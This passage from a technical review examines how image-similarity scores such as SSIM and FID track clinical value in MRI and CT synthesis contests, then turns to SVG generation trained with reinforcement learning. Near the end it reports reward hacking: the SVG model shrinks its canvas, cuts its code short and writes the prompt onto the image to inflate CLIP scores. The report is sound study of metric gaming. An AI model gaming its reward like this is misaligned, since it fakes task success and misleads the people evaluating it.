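To measure the dose error, the organisers designed a treatment plan on the real CT and recalculated the same plan on the synthetic one. The pass rate is the share of points where γ is at most 1. For a point *r* in the synthetic dose map, the program searches the real dose map for the point *q* that gives the smallest value of:

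γ = √[(distance from *r* to *q* / 2 mm)² + (dose difference between *r* and *q* / 2%)²]

If the dose at *r* differs by 1% from the real dose 1 mm away, γ is at most 0.71 and the point passes. A dose map that is correct except for a 1 mm shift can therefore pass everywhere, whereas a small shift in an image lowers SSIM sharply. Proton dose is more sensitive to image errors, because protons stop at a depth that depends on all the tissue they have crossed.

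The contest tested only recalculation, but a hospital planning from MRI alone would also have to design the plan on the synthetic CT. Rogowski and colleagues deliberately left that step out to keep differences between plans from affecting the comparison.

### Correlations in the two contests

The table shows some of the rank correlations from SynthRAD2025. For mean absolute error, a negative correlation is desirable because a lower error is better.

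| Measures compared | MRI track | Cone-beam track |
|---|---|---|
| MS-SSIM and organ overlap | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mean absolute error and photon pass rate | −0.50 | −0.81 |
| Mean absolute error and proton pass rate | −0.52 | −0.71 |
| Dose-volume error and any other measure | 0.18 or weaker | 0.18 or weaker |

MS-SSIM was a fair guide to whether organs kept their shape, but its link to dose depended on the track. Rogowski and colleagues conclude that image quality alone cannot be used to judge dose accuracy.

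These coefficients appear to treat each patient's result from each entry as a separate data point. Averaging the results for each entry leads to a very different conclusion. Ranking the 12 entries in the MRI track by average MS-SSIM produces nearly the same order as ranking them by average dose results. The rank correlation is about 0.96 for the two pass rates and the proton dose-volume error, and 0.94 for the photon dose-volume error.

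The two sets of figures are compatible. A patient's dose-volume error probably depends heavily on where the tumour lies and which organs are next to it, and averaging over many patients removes most of that variation. MS-SSIM is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular patient's dose is right, but it separates strong networks from weak ones quite well. It is less useful among the closely matched top networks, where most late tuning takes place. KoalAI had the highest MS-SSIM but was only third of the top four on the photon pass rate.

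The previous contest, SynthRAD2023, had a less encouraging result. In their report on it, Huijben, Terpstra and colleagues (2024) found no significant correlation between image similarity and dose accuracy. Their data came from 1,080 patients at three Dutch hospitals and covered the brain and pelvis. In the cone-beam track, the winner had an SSIM of 0.906 and the sixth-placed team 0.879, but their photon pass rates were 99.5% and 99.6%.

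The photon test may have been too easy. In the MRI track, an image with the body filled with water had a pass rate of 96.7%, compared with 78.1% in 2025, when the scans included lungs. All 18 ranked teams had pass rates between 96.4% and 99.0%, which left little variation for SSIM to predict. The proton results varied more, and across the teams' averages, the proton pass rate has a rank correlation of 0.81 with SSIM, compared with 0.55 for the photon pass rate. The 2023 contest is therefore weak evidence that SSIM is unrelated to dose, although it shows that a large difference in SSIM can be clinically irrelevant.

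For one of the organisers' baselines, Huijben and colleagues replaced every value in the real CTs with one of five, for air, fat, soft tissue, bone marrow and hard bone. In the cone-beam track, these crude images had an SSIM of 0.837, lower than that of 13 of the 14 teams, but their photon pass rate was 99.9%, higher than any team's. The comparison is unfair, since no team had the real CT to start from, but it suggests that a photon calculation depends mainly on having the right type of tissue in the right place. A network that raises its SSIM by rendering finer variations within soft tissue may therefore be no better for photon treatment. The five values were too coarse for protons, and ten teams did better than the baseline there.

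These correlations cannot show what happens when a developer tunes one network to raise its score. The entries differed in design, computing time and the care taken in preparing the data, and a skilled team may do well on both MS-SSIM and dose without either causing the other. DeepSyn and Faking_it, the two MRI-track teams that put SSIM into their loss, came sixth and seventh, but they differed from the leaders in many other ways. A weak correlation is also inconclusive, because a measure near its ceiling cannot rise much. Neither contest ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train the same network with and without tuning on SSIM and calculate the dose for both versions.

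### When the reference is out of place

Paired training assumes that each point in the MRI corresponds to the same point in the CT. But the patient has moved, breathed and perhaps lost weight between the scans, so software deforms the CT to fit the MRI. This step, called registration, always leaves some errors.

In *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision*, Boussot, Hémon and colleagues (2026) examined how registration errors affect training and scores. They distinguish two effects. When the errors vary from patient to patient, the network sees the same kind of edge in slightly different places and learns to blur it. The network can also learn systematic errors, such as placing the diaphragm a little too high if the registration software regularly does so.

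The team trained one network design on two versions of the SynthRAD data, which they had aligned by different methods. The contest's official method, based on the program Elastix, matches the images' intensities. The team's own method, IMPACT, matches features from neural networks. IMPACT was somewhat more accurate on average, with an organ-outline overlap of 0.758 against 0.724, though not in the abdomen. Boussot and colleagues treat neither alignment as the truth, and they scored each network against references aligned in both ways.

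| Alignment for training | Alignment for scoring | MRI: error in HU | MRI: SSIM | Cone-beam: error in HU | Cone-beam: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | IMPACT | 63.6 | 0.927 | 58.8 | 0.937 |
| IMPACT | Official | 72.5 | 0.918 | 69.2 | 0.920 |
| Official | Official | 67.0 | 0.924 | 61.3 | 0.930 |
| Official | IMPACT | 68.3 | 0.920 | 65.7 | 0.921 |

The first two rows describe the same synthetic CTs scored against different references. Changing the reference raised the error by 14.0% in the MRI track and 17.7% in the cone-beam track. The error rose less for the networks trained on the official alignment, by 2.0% and 7.2%, but they too scored best against the alignment they were trained on.

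For a fair comparison, the team tested the networks on two reference sets that depended on neither method. One consisted of 24 MRI scans that experts had aligned with CTs by hand. For the other, the team simulated cone-beam scans directly from CTs, so that the two matched by construction. The IMPACT-trained networks did better on both. Their SSIM was 0.899 against 0.889 on the expert-aligned scans, and their error on the simulated scans was 9% to 15% lower, depending on the part of the body.

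The contest's public leaderboard ranked them in the opposite order. On the MRI validation scans, the network trained on the official alignment had an error of 68.2 HU and the IMPACT-trained one 75.8 HU. Organ overlap also favoured the official alignment, by 0.72 to 0.70, presumably because the reference outlines came from the same deformed CTs. Several tests by Boussot and colleagues, who competed as BreizhCT, had indicated that the IMPACT-trained version preserved the patient's anatomy better. They submitted the other version because the public scores favoured it, and came third in both tracks. Their decision is a good example of Goodhart's law, which they cite.

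Boussot and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error could come from registration alone. They deformed real CTs with the official method, mapped them back with IMPACT, and compared the results with the originals. No network generated these images. The average error was 60 HU in the MRI track and 53 HU in the cone-beam track, compared with 65 and 48 HU for the best contest entries. The best cone-beam entry was therefore closer to its references, on average, than real CTs were to slightly displaced copies of themselves. The team attributes such results partly to smoothing. The displaced CTs preserved organ outlines better than the team's synthetic CTs did, with overlaps of 0.82 and 0.76 against 0.74 and 0.70. At this level, a slightly better score may only mean that a network has adapted to the contest's alignment.

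A further experiment supports the explanation. The team added a loss that compares images through the features of SAM, a network trained to outline objects. On the MRI track, where the official references were misaligned, this loss made the images sharper but raised the error from 67.0 to 73.2 HU. On the simulated cone-beam scans, where the reference was exactly aligned, the same loss reduced the error from 111.9 to 106.3 HU.

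The study used a single network design, and its authors have an interest in IMPACT doing well. One of their measures of anatomical accuracy uses features from IMPACT, so the expert-aligned and simulated scans are stronger evidence. The consequences for treatment may also be small. BreizhCT had the highest photon pass rate in the MRI track, and Boussot and colleagues accept that some dependence on imperfect references may be tolerable for dose calculation. However, the organisers calculated the reference dose on the deformed CTs, so the dose results also depended on the alignment.

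### Images that look real

One way to avoid depending on a misaligned reference is to ask whether an image looks real. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, tried this with patients who had large pituitary tumours. Before operating, surgeons want to know whether such a tumour is soft enough to remove by suction or so fibrous that they will have to cut it. Diffusion-weighted MRI, which measures the movement of water in tissue, can help predict this but takes extra scanning time. Wu and colleagues trained a network to produce three kinds of diffusion image from an ordinary MRI scan. The average SSIM was between 0.93 and 0.96.

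Two neuroradiologists, with 10 and 12 years of MRI experience, each tried to tell 75 real images from 75 synthetic ones. Their accuracies were 0.487 and 0.520, where guessing would give 0.5. Both called most images real, including about 83% of the real ones and 81% of the synthetic ones.

The result shows that the synthetic images looked real, but not whether they were correct, because a realistic image could show a soft tumour when the patient's tumour is fibrous. The readers also rated their diagnostic confidence almost equally for real and synthetic images, but they could be just as confident about a realistic image that was wrong.

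Wu and colleagues therefore tested correctness separately. They trained a classifier to predict the surgeon's findings and measured how often it ranked a fibrous tumour above a soft one. On 51 test patients, it did so 84% of the time with the three synthetic images combined, 86% with the real diffusion images, and 61% with the ordinary scan. The synthetic images passed both tests, so the study is not an example of images that look realistic but are wrong.

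The study shows that the reader test and the classifier test can give different results. The readers found all three kinds of synthetic image about equally hard to detect. For one kind, the classifier ranked the tumours correctly 70% of the time with the synthetic version and 79% with the real one. For the other two, it did slightly better with the synthetic version. With so few patients, all these differences could be due to chance.

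The network had no information about the patient beyond the ordinary scan, so the improvement over that scan may have come from making faint signs in it easier for the classifier to use. A similar improvement in 69 patients from three other hospitals, from 59% to 81%, makes it less likely that the result was due to chance.

#### Adding and removing tumours

Training for realism can cause errors that matter to a patient. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, using CycleGAN, which does not need paired scans. One network translates the image, a second translates it back, and discriminators check whether the results look like real images of each kind. If none of the real target images contains a tumour, a tumour makes a translated image look fake, so the first network learns to remove it. Requiring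 the second network to recover the original image does not reliably prevent this, because the first can hide the necessary information in details of the translated image.

The experiment converted one type of brain MRI into another, using simulated scans. Half of CycleGAN's input images always contained tumours, while the share of target images with tumours rose from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. As that share rose, a classifier found tumours in more of the translated test images, including those of healthy brains. With a target set of only healthy images, CycleGAN erased tumours.

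Cohen and colleagues also trained networks on paired images, for 33 models in all. Some used a discriminator that saw both images of a pair, and others used only the mean absolute error. The networks trained on the absolute error were the least biased, and they failed badly only when the training set contained no tumours. For natural photographs, by contrast, losses that favour realism tend to produce the images people prefer.

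The classifier was only 80% accurate and no doctor looked at the images, so the exact rates mean little. The target sets were deliberately exaggerated, but hospitals collect unbalanced data, and the mechanism does not require an extreme imbalance. Cohen and colleagues advise against letting doctors interpret such images without a way to verify the translation, though they don't object to using the images as extra training data for other programs.

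Adversarial training can work when other losses constrain the output using the patient's own scan. MixCT combined a discriminator with paired losses and a loss for organ outlines. It had the best organ overlap in the MRI track of SynthRAD2025 and won the cone-beam track.

#### Automatic realism scores

Developers often measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of neural-network features in two collections of images. A lower score is better, and FID doesn't require a matching reference for each image. In *Rethinking Perceptual Metrics for Medical Image Translation*, Konz, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked whether FID agreed with a segmentation test on four translation methods. Their first task was to make breast MRI scans from one manufacturer's machines look like those from another's.

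CycleGAN improved FID from 144 for the untranslated scans to 107, the best result of the four. But a program that outlined glandular tissue did worse on CycleGAN's images than on the untranslated scans, with the overlap falling from 0.651 to 0.529. A developer who chose the method by FID would have made the scans less useful for outlining this tissue.

In the second task, translating MRI scans of the lower spine into CTs, the method with the best FID, 208, had a bone overlap of just 0.138. SPADE had the worst FID, 251, but an overlap of 0.942, which was almost guaranteed because it received the bone outlines as input. The first method's low overlap still shows that its images could resemble CTs as a group while placing the bones wrongly. Konz and colleagues caution that FID may be inaccurate for collections as small as theirs.

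### Tests based on the clinical task

Some tasks need a doctor to assess the results. *Synthetic MRI from radiotherapy planning CT images for Head‐and‐Neck Cancer* reports on the reverse translation, from CT to MRI, intended to help doctors see the edge of a tumour. Two radiation oncologists outlined tumours on synthetic MRIs of ten test patients. The study compared their outlines with those the treating doctors had drawn on the real MRIs.

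The average MS-SSIM was 0.82. For the main tumour, the overlap between outlines was only 0.56 for one oncologist and 0.60 for the other. Near where they differed most, the outlines were on average 15 and 11 mm apart. For affected lymph nodes, the overlaps were 0.74 and 0.72, close to the 0.73 to 0.76 found when several experts outline nodes on real MRIs.

Some of the disagreement arose because the two oncologists had no access to the CT, the diagnosis or the patient's history, which the treating doctors would normally have. The study also lacked the most informative comparison, in which oncologists would outline the tumours on the original CTs under the same conditions. Without it, the results cannot show whether the synthetic MRI was any better than the CT it was made from.

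The network had two stages. The second refined the output of the first and raised SSIM by 0.73%, a statistically significant gain that appeared in most slices. The oncologists outlined only the final images, so it is unknown whether the refinement helped them.

A task-based measure can also become a training target. Several leading SynthRAD2025 teams, including KoalAI and BreizhCT, trained with losses that compared real and synthetic CTs using features from TotalSegmentator, the program used to compute the segmentation scores, or from a network derived from it. Their organ-overlap scores were therefore not an independent check on their images. These losses may well have preserved anatomy, and the same teams did well on dose, but a different segmentation program would have been a fairer test.

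Rogowski and colleagues suggest that future networks could include dose in their loss function. This would bring training much closer to what the hospital wants. The contest would then need another way to check the results, such as designing treatment plans on the synthetic CT and recalculating their dose on the real one.

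## MRI reconstruction: a contest scored by SSIM and then by radiologists

The 2019 and 2020 fastMRI contests used SSIM to choose the finalists and radiologists to pick the winners. The radiologists' choices generally matched the SSIM scores when one entry was clearly ahead. But some high-scoring images omitted real abnormalities or contained invented anatomy.

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which it records line by line in a grid called k-space. Software then converts the grid into an image. Recording fewer lines shortens the scan, but many different images then fit the same measurements, and the software has to produce just one of them. At 4-fold acceleration the scanner records about a quarter of the lines, and at 8-fold about an eighth. For both contests the organisers deleted lines from complete scans, so they had a reference image for every entry.

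### How the two contests worked

*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) reports on the first contest, which used 1,594 knee scans and drew 33 submissions. The contest had a 4-fold track, an 8-fold track, and a simplified 4-fold track that simulated a scanner with a single receiver coil. Seven radiologists ranked each track's four highest-SSIM entries by overall image quality.

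The 2020 contest moved to brain scans and received 19 submissions from eight groups. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest's three tracks: 4-fold, 8-fold and Transfer. Transfer entrants had to reconstruct 4-fold scans from GE and Philips machines after training only on Siemens scans.

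This time three entries per track reached the final. A neuroradiologist chose six scans for each track, 18 in all, most of them showing problems such as tumours and strokes. Six radiologists, who did not know which team had made which image, ranked the entries by how well they showed the pathology. This came closer than the 2019 judging to measuring how useful the images were for diagnosis. However, the radiologists had the complete scan beside them, so the contest did not test whether they would have found a lesion without it.

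All five teams that reached the 2020 finals had also trained on SSIM or its multiscale variant, MS-SSIM. AIRS Medical, ATB and ResoNNance used SSIM as the loss. MRRecon and Neurospin combined MS-SSIM with the mean absolute error, and Neurospin gave MS-SSIM 98% of the weight. The contest therefore shows how well SSIM ranks images from models trained on it or its variant, but not whether another loss would have produced better images.

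### Agreement on the winner

The table shows the 2020 finalists. A rank of 1 is best.

| Track | Team | SSIM | Average rank from radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| 4-fold | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| 4-fold | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| 8-fold | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| 8-fold | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| 8-fold | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
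| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

AIRS Medical won every track on both SSIM and the radiologists' rankings. In 16 of the 18 scans, the radiologists ranked the entry with the top SSIM best, whereas chance alone would produce about six such matches. In the Transfer track, the full order of entries was the same on both measures. This agreement would be very unlikely if tuning on SSIM had destroyed its connection with image quality.

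The 18 scans are not 18 independent tests, though, because nearly all the matches came from one team, AIRS Medical. That team also had the largest network, with 200 million adjustable values, and prepared its data differently from the others, so its success does not prove that raising SSIM improves an image. Muckley and colleagues found a similar relation for PSNR and normalised mean squared error, so the agreement was not specific to SSIM.

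The 2019 results favour SSIM more specifically. In both the 8-fold and single-coil tracks, five of the seven radiologists ranked the entry with the highest SSIM first, and the other two ranked it second. Ranking the single-coil finalists by squared error would have almost reversed the radiologists' order.

### Small differences in score

In the 2020 contest, ATB's SSIM was higher than Neurospin's by 0.001 in the 4-fold track and 0.002 in the 8-fold track, but the radiologists gave Neurospin the better average rank in both.

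Six radiologists ranked six scans per track, so each average comes from 36 rankings. At 8-fold, the gap between 2.25 and 2.28 is one place in one of those rankings, effectively a tie. At 4-fold the gap was ten places, but the radiologists often disagreed. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.46 at 4-fold and 0.39 at 8-fold. It was 0.78 in the Transfer track, where the scores were further apart. The swaps are therefore weak evidence that SSIM put the two teams in the wrong order, and mainly show that neither SSIM nor six radiologists could reliably separate them.

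The 4-fold track of 2019 was even closer. The table gives the radiologists' average ratings on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) and the average rank.

| Team | SSIM | Average rank | Artefacts | Sharpness | Diagnostic confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips & LUMC | 0.927 | 2.29 | 2.71 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| MSDC-RNN | 0.927 | 2.29 | 2.57 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| holykspace | 0.927 | 2.71 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.86 |
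| AM | 0.928 | 2.71 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

AM had the highest SSIM but tied for last place in the radiologists' ranking. Knoll and colleagues conclude that the four entries were most likely equal in quality, in line with their similar SSIM scores, and that personal taste decided the ranking. The almost identical ratings for diagnostic confidence support this conclusion. However, the two preferred entries were sharper and had more artefacts than the other two, a difference that the SSIM scores did not reflect.

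Radiologists can also strongly prefer one of two submissions with nearly equal SSIM. In the 8-fold track of 2019, Philips & LUMC and AM both scored 0.901 to three decimal places, but their average ranks were 1.29 and 3.00. Radiologists rated the Philips & LUMC images much better for sharpness and diagnostic confidence.

The radiologists' ranking matched the SSIM order in seven of the nine possible pairs of finalists in 2020, all with an SSIM gap of at least 0.004, but not in the two pairs with smaller gaps. This threshold applies only to the contest's data and settings. Still, a search that keeps every SSIM gain of 0.001 would be acting on differences that radiologists could not confirm even in this contest.

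### Scoring the noise around the patient

Some differences in SSIM came from the image background rather than the patient. A modern scanner has many receiver coils, and the contests combined the coil images by root sum of squares, which squares the coils' values at each pixel, adds them and takes the square root. The air around a patient gives no signal, so those pixels contain only random noise. Because squares are never negative, the noise does not cancel out and leaves a faint grey haze in the reference image.

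A reconstruction with clean black air then scores lower. Suppose the haze averages 2% of the data range and the output is black there. The luminance term is 0.01² / (0.02² + 0.01²), or 0.2. If air fills 40% of the picture, the average score falls by about 0.32, even if the rest of the image is perfect.

In 2020, the team HungryGrads set the background almost to zero and had SSIM scores between 0.4 and 0.5 in every track. Muckley and colleagues estimate that the dark background lowered its scores by about 0.3, a loss they call clinically irrelevant. By comparison, the scores of the three finalists in the 4-fold track were within 0.005 of one another.

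The organisers later recalculated the scores with the background masked out. HungryGrads improved markedly but would still have missed the finals, while ATB would have reached the Transfer final. The background, which is only empty air, had therefore affected which brain images the radiologists saw.

*Σ-net* (Schlemper, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team holykspace adapted its images to the haze in the 2019 contest. Most of the team's networks combined the coil signals using maps of where each coil is sensitive. This leaves less haze, so the images did not match the official reference, especially on fat-suppressed scans, which are noisier. The team trained an extra network, with SSIM as its loss, to make its images look like the reference. The team also filled the background with an estimate of the average noise level.

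The team built the extra network only for the contest. It wrote that the conversion "has no practical relevance" and made its original images look worse. This fits the definition of reward hacking, although the team declared it and the rules allowed it. The team, not independent readers, judged how the images looked.

Schlemper and colleagues also had a sharper network that they did not submit on its own. They had adjusted it further to fit the measurements of each new scan, and thought it "would suit the human eye best". At 4-fold acceleration, its average SSIM was 0.909, compared with 0.921 for their entry, which averaged the images from several networks. Averaging removes random errors but also some texture.

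The scores favoured smooth images even with a cleaner reference. *Σ-net* (Hammernik, Schlemper and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up paper with the same main title, replaced the official reference with one that used the sensitivity maps. Of the networks compared, the one with the highest scores still produced the blurriest images. Adjusting that network to each scan, or adding an adversarial loss, improved the texture but lowered the scores.

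### Invented vessels and missing injuries

Several finalists in 2020 produced hallucinations in images with high SSIM:

- At 4-fold, Neurospin's network created a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal nearby.
- At 8-fold, ATB's network added a bright line that resembled a gap filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and blurred the edge of a tumour.
- In the Transfer track, ResoNNance's network added what looked like a sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface, or a prominent vessel.

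In other cases, a network turned an abnormality into what looked like normal anatomy. Muckley and colleagues consider this especially problematic because a radiologist has no reason to question a normal-looking vessel. They knew of no automatic method that could have detected such errors for the contest.

None of these teams used an adversarial loss. SSIM does penalise invented detail, as the example of the hair showed, but only in the windows that contain it. With 7 × 7 pixel windows, a false vessel 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels long in a 320 × 320 pixel image would affect about 234 window positions, or 0.23% of the image. Even if SSIM dropped from 1 to 0 in all of them, the score for that slice would fall by only 0.0023, and the average over a scan of 15 slices would fall by 0.00015.

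Missing lesions are just as hard to detect with an average score. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of erasing a small stroke, about 6 mm across, from a scan of the whole brain. Even if the squared error inside the stroke were 100 times that elsewhere, PSNR would change by only about 0.03 decibels. The calculation relies on simple assumptions and does not show how often networks erase strokes.

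In the 2019 contest, none of the four finalists' 4-fold images showed a small bony growth in a knee, and none of their 8-fold images showed a torn meniscus clearly. Knoll and colleagues note that any method might have lost the bony growth at 4-fold acceleration, because the remaining measurements may not have contained enough information. In that case no choice of loss function would have recovered it, but judging the pipeline by SSIM would still not reveal that it was missing.

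SSIM also has no value at which an image becomes safe to use. In 2020, several radiologists said that none of the 8-fold or Transfer track reconstructions would be acceptable. AIRS Medical's average SSIM at 8-fold was 0.952, only 0.012 below its 4-fold score on a different set of scans. The radiologists were not unanimous, and their average ratings of AIRS Medical's 8-fold images for artefacts, sharpness and contrast were all better than 2, on a scale where 3 meant an effect on diagnosis. The objections probably reflect the worst images more than the typical ones, but doctors need to be able to rely on both.

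### What a filter can miss

Filtering entries by SSIM first saved the radiologists a great deal of work. In 2019 each radiologist looked at 1,840 images from the finalists alone, and reading every entry would have multiplied that number. Such a filter is reasonable if it removes only entries that radiologists would also reject.

Neither contest tested this, because radiologists saw no entry that was eliminated by its SSIM score. In the 4-fold track of 2020, the fourth-placed team scored at least 0.955, within 0.004 of Neurospin. It could have depicted the pathology better than Neurospin, as Neurospin did compared with ATB, but radiologists did not see its images. Similarly, a network like holykspace's sharper version might have missed the final because it produced the images radiologists preferred.

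If radiologists had also read the entries below the cut-off, their judgements might have agreed more closely with SSIM, since large differences are easier to see. But an entry like HungryGrads' could have had usable images despite a very low score, which would have weakened the agreement. Reading a few randomly chosen entries from below the cut-off would have given an estimate of how often the filter wrongly excludes an entry.

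Entrants also knew they had to pass the filter before anyone would look at their images. Some told the organisers they saw a trade-off between SSIM, which encourages smoothing, and what radiologists want. Muckley and colleagues suggest letting teams submit a second version intended for human viewers, shown alongside the complete scan so that radiologists can check for hallucinations.

### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

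Later studies still support using SSIM to find gross failures. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (2025) tested a commercial-style reconstruction program on 408 accelerated samples, and readers reviewed 36 image sets. More than 90% of the reconstructions scored above 0.90, and the few unusually low scores corresponded to artefacts that the readers had noted. A hospital could use such a score to flag images for inspection, but this result provides little evidence about errors in the high-scoring majority.

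Few studies compare similarity scores directly with readers' assessments. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and its evaluation, and found only 18 that recorded both on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between a similarity score and radiologists' diagnostic assessments of deep-learning reconstructions. The reviewers classified the studies mainly from titles and abstracts, so the true numbers may be higher.

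How closely SSIM follows radiologists' confidence depends on what they are looking for. In *Correlation of objective image quality metrics with radiologists' diagnostic confidence*, Pryde, Rioux and colleagues (2025) accelerated brain scans of 18 people up to 7-fold. Three neuroradiologists assessed long-standing damage from poor blood supply and decided whether there was a recent stroke. The rank correlation between SSIM and their confidence was 0.50 for the old damage and 0.05 for recent stroke.

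The figure is low because the neuroradiologists' confidence hardly varied, so no score could have predicted it. They identified recent strokes correctly at every acceleration, probably because they also had an unaccelerated type of scan on which such strokes stand out. A developer who rejected the faster scan because of its SSIM would have given up speed without improving this diagnosis. The study used compressed sensing, which reconstructs images without a trained network, so it does not test how networks tuned on SSIM behave.

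Newer networks can produce images that look better than the reference, but SSIM counts any departure from the reference as an error. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* reports an SSIM of 0.986 to 0.995 between deep-learning and conventional scans of the eye sockets. Those values suggest almost no change, but the deep-learning images were clearly sharper by a separate measure, and readers rated them higher.

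Higher ratings for appearance do not guarantee better diagnosis. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists to look for cancer in scans of 120 patients and to rate the images from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Detection here is the probability that a radiologist is more suspicious of a patient with significant cancer than of one without.

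| Scan | SSIM | Overall visual quality | Cancer detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1 (reference) | 2.74 | 0.86 |
| 3-fold | 0.91 | 2.84 | 0.82 |
| 6-fold | 0.90 | 2.81 | 0.80 |

The radiologists found the 3-fold images significantly sharper and less noisy than the full scan, but detection was lower. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and only 25 patients had significant cancer, so it could be due to chance or a real loss. When the radiologists added a different, unaccelerated type of scan, as they would in practice, detection fell only from 0.88 to 0.85.

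Readers also continue to disagree about images of similar quality. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, one neuroradiologist rated 2-fold accelerated scans significantly higher than standard scans on several measures. A second, who read 21 of the 80 patients, found no significant difference except in noise, where the standard scans did better. With so few readers, the result depends heavily on who they are.

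In the most recent large test, SSIM scores were again high and radiologists were again satisfied. Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, trained a network mainly on simulated measurements made from ordinary photographs. On scans unlike the main fastMRI brain data, its SSIM was 0.008 to 0.045 higher than the next best method's. Its SSIM also fell less on unfamiliar scans, the problem posed by the Transfer track, dropping by at most 0.033, compared with up to 0.067 for the type of network the 2020 organisers had supplied as a baseline.

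In a blinded study of 150 scans, radiologists gave the new network consistently high marks for diagnostic usability. This is consistent with 2020, when SSIM and radiologists agreed on the clear winners. But because nearly all the marks were high, the study cannot establish whether a further SSIM gain of 0.008 makes a scan more useful.

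## Vector graphics, super-resolution, video and text-to-image generation

A model that writes vector graphics can raise its score without improving the drawing by changing either the canvas size or the length of the code, whereas a network that reconstructs an MRI scan can change only the pixels of its output. Most pipelines in these areas optimise something other than SSIM. Vector-graphics systems usually combine a pixel error with learned similarity scores, and video engineers tune encoders for SSIM or for a newer score called VMAF. Text-to-image systems have no reference image, so they cannot use SSIM.

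### Rewarding a drawing by its rendered image

An SVG file stores a picture as drawing commands, such as a circle of a certain size and colour, and a renderer turns the commands into pixels. Vision-language models can convert a pixel image into SVG code. Developers first train them to copy existing code one token (a short piece of text) at a time. This stage does not use the rendered result, so the loss penalises code that differs from the reference even if it draws the same picture. Comparing rendered images would avoid this, but gradients cannot pass back through the choice of tokens.

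Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished program. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 programs for the same picture, rendered them all and calculated a reward for each. They then subtracted the average of the 64 rewards from each one. Training makes the tokens in above-average programs more likely and those in below-average programs less likely. Because this update doesn't depend on why a program scored well, it can reinforce a trick that raises the score as easily as a better drawing.

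The main image reward was a pixel error rather than SSIM:

image reward = 1 − (average squared difference between the normalised images)

Normalising shifts and scales an image so that its pixels have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the program normalises each image as a whole, the average squared difference is 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two images. The reward is then 2ρ − 1, with a lower limit of −1. This reward is closely related to SSIM's structure term, but is calculated once for the whole image instead of patch by patch. A drawing with the right pattern but washed-out contrast would get the maximum reward.

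Rodriguez and colleagues combined this reward with others. One compared edges, another used the learned similarity measure DreamSim, and a third favoured short code. They reported SSIM scores but never used SSIM as a reward.

### Three ways the model cheated

An SVG file specifies the size of its own canvas in its view box. The scoring program originally rendered each drawing at that size and shrank the reference picture to the same size. The model learned to specify a canvas of one unit by one unit, which removed almost all the detail from both images and made them easy to match. The team fixed this by always rendering at the size and proportions of the reference.

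An SSIM reward would have had the same weakness, because the fault was in the resizing, not the similarity formula. The output could influence its own score, as with the data range in torchmetrics.

The second trick involved code length. With *L* as the length of the model's code and *R* as the length of the reference code, the length reward was:

length reward = 1 − (max(0, *L* − *R*/2) / *R*)²

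The length reward is 0.75 for code as long as the reference and 1 for code half as long. The model wrote shorter and shorter programs until its output was unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the reward continuing to rise below half the reference length, but their printed formula gives a constant 1 in that range. The formula therefore rewarded shortening only down to half the reference length, though it did not discourage further cuts. The researchers tried giving a reward of −1 to any program shorter than half the reference. Training was more stable when they instead gave the length reward a weight of only 0.1 at first and increased it later.

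The third trick appeared when the model had to draw from a written description. The reward came partly from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. SVG has a command for displaying text, and the model used it to write the description onto the canvas, which earned high CLIP scores. In response, the team removed such text before rendering and added a larger vision-language model as a judge. A model could still draw the letters as ordinary curves, although the paper reports no such case.

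The clearest improvement in this task was in a score from a vision-language judge, which rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5 on one set of descriptions. The training reward included a similar judge from the same family, so this is weaker evidence than a human rating would have been.

### SSIM fell on unfamiliar drawings

With these fixes, reinforcement learning improved every similarity score on complex drawings from the same source as the training data. The team then tested the models on emoji, letters and icons from collections not used in training. The table gives the results for the larger model. Higher SSIM and lower LPIPS are better.

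| Test drawings | SSIM before | SSIM after | LPIPS before | LPIPS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0.166 | 0.097 |
| Emoji | 0.819 | 0.739 | 0.241 | 0.211 |
| Letters | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.103 | 0.074 |
| Icons | 0.883 | 0.816 | 0.134 | 0.121 |

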